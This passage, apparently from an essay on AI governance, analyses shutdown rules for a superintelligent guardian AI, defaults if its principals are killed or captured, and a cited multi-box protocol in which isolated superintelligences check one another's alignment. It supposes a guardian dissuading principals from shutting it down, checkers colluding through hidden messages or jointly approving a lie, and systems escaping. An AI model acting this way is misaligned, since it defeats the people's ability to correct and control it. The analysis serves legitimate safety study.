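| Restart it | Three | It stays off | People remain unprotected while the principals argue |
| Act outside a standing mandate | Three | It does not act | A real threat may strike first |
| Amend the rule | Four, confirmed again a year later | The old rule stays | Nobody can correct an outdated rule in time |

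Letting any one principal stop the guardian would be the safest choice if stopping it did no harm, but stopping it switches off everyone's protection. If each of five principals has an illustrative 5% chance of being corrupt, there is a 22.6% chance that at least one corrupt principal could do this alone. Requiring two principals to agree cuts the chance that corrupt principals could stop the guardian to 2.3%. If each principal is also unavailable 5% of the time, the chance that fewer than two can be reached is only about 0.003%.

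Requiring two of the five principals to order a shutdown makes it easier for the guardian to talk its way out of one, because it needs to dissuade only four of them instead of all five. If it could dissuade each principal independently 80% of the time, it would avoid a shutdown 74% of the time under the two-person rule and 33% of the time if any one principal could act. The right choice therefore depends on whether the principals fear the guardian more than one another. The shutdown must also work through hardware, since a disobedient AI could ignore an instruction.

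### When the principals are dead or captured

An attack might kill all five principals at once, so the guardian would need a default for that case. If it shut down, anyone who wanted to disable it would have a reason to kill the principals. If it kept following its last orders, it might do so for years after those orders had stopped making sense, with nobody able to correct it. If control passed to successors, a faction could fake the deaths or dispute who the successors were. If the guardian could choose new principals or act on its own judgement, it would have the power of a ruler.

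The least dangerous default is probably for the guardian to continue only the defensive tasks its principals had already approved, with no new powers or amendments, until successors named in advance by separate bodies take office. If none has done so by a fixed date, the guardian would shut down. This would leave people unprotected if the whole appointment system collapsed, but it would not keep them permanently under an AI that nobody can correct.

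Captured principals are harder to deal with because a gate would still accept their signatures. Each principal could have a secret duress code that looked like an approval but put the guardian into the same narrow default, so a coerced principal could block an order without openly refusing. That would not help if three principals had joined the plot willingly. The guardian would then have to obey them or decide for itself that they had lost their authority, and a guardian with its own goals could use that power to dismiss honest principals.

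### Superintelligences that check one another

If people can't judge a superintelligence's claims, other superintelligences might be able to. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes keeping several very different ones in isolation, where they can communicate only through a recorded channel. Each can submit a proof that it is aligned, meaning roughly that it has the goals people intend. The others assess the proof without seeing one another's verdicts, and the protocol accepts the majority view of the largest group that consistently agrees. The protocol releases a system only if that system has a good record and several others with good records have verified its proof.

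Negozio compares this to a professor who separates students who say a flat tyre made them miss an exam, then asks each one which tyre it was. Liars who can't confer will probably give different answers. The same method could help the principals with the laboratory order if isolated AI systems each examined the guardian's evidence before the vote.

But the students might all say the front right tyre because it is the obvious guess. AI systems with similar training could likewise make the same mistake, or all see an advantage in approving one another's release. If three checkers each independently miss a false claim 10% of the time, all three will miss it once in a thousand times. A 5% chance that they share a flaw that hides the false claim from all of them raises the risk from 0.1% to 5.1%. Negozio assumes that the systems are very different and securely isolated, but leaves others to work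 out how to achieve either.

The systems might also collude through hidden messages in their submissions. The protocol terminates any system caught doing this and gives a large reward to the system that reports it. Negozio argues that if nobody detects a message, nobody has received it, so it can't support collusion. Negozio overlooks the possibility that a recipient understands the message but doesn't report it because it expects to gain more from colluding than from the reward.

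Each extra checker adds risk, because it is another superintelligence that might escape. If ten checkers each had an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one would escape is 9.6%.

Negozio keeps people out of the verification because they would be slow and easy to deceive. For a guardian's orders, the principals could keep the final vote and use the checkers only as a warning. If the checkers disagreed about an order, the principals would delay it until people had found evidence they could judge for themselves. But if the checkers all supported the same lie, they wouldn't disagree, and the principals would get no warning.
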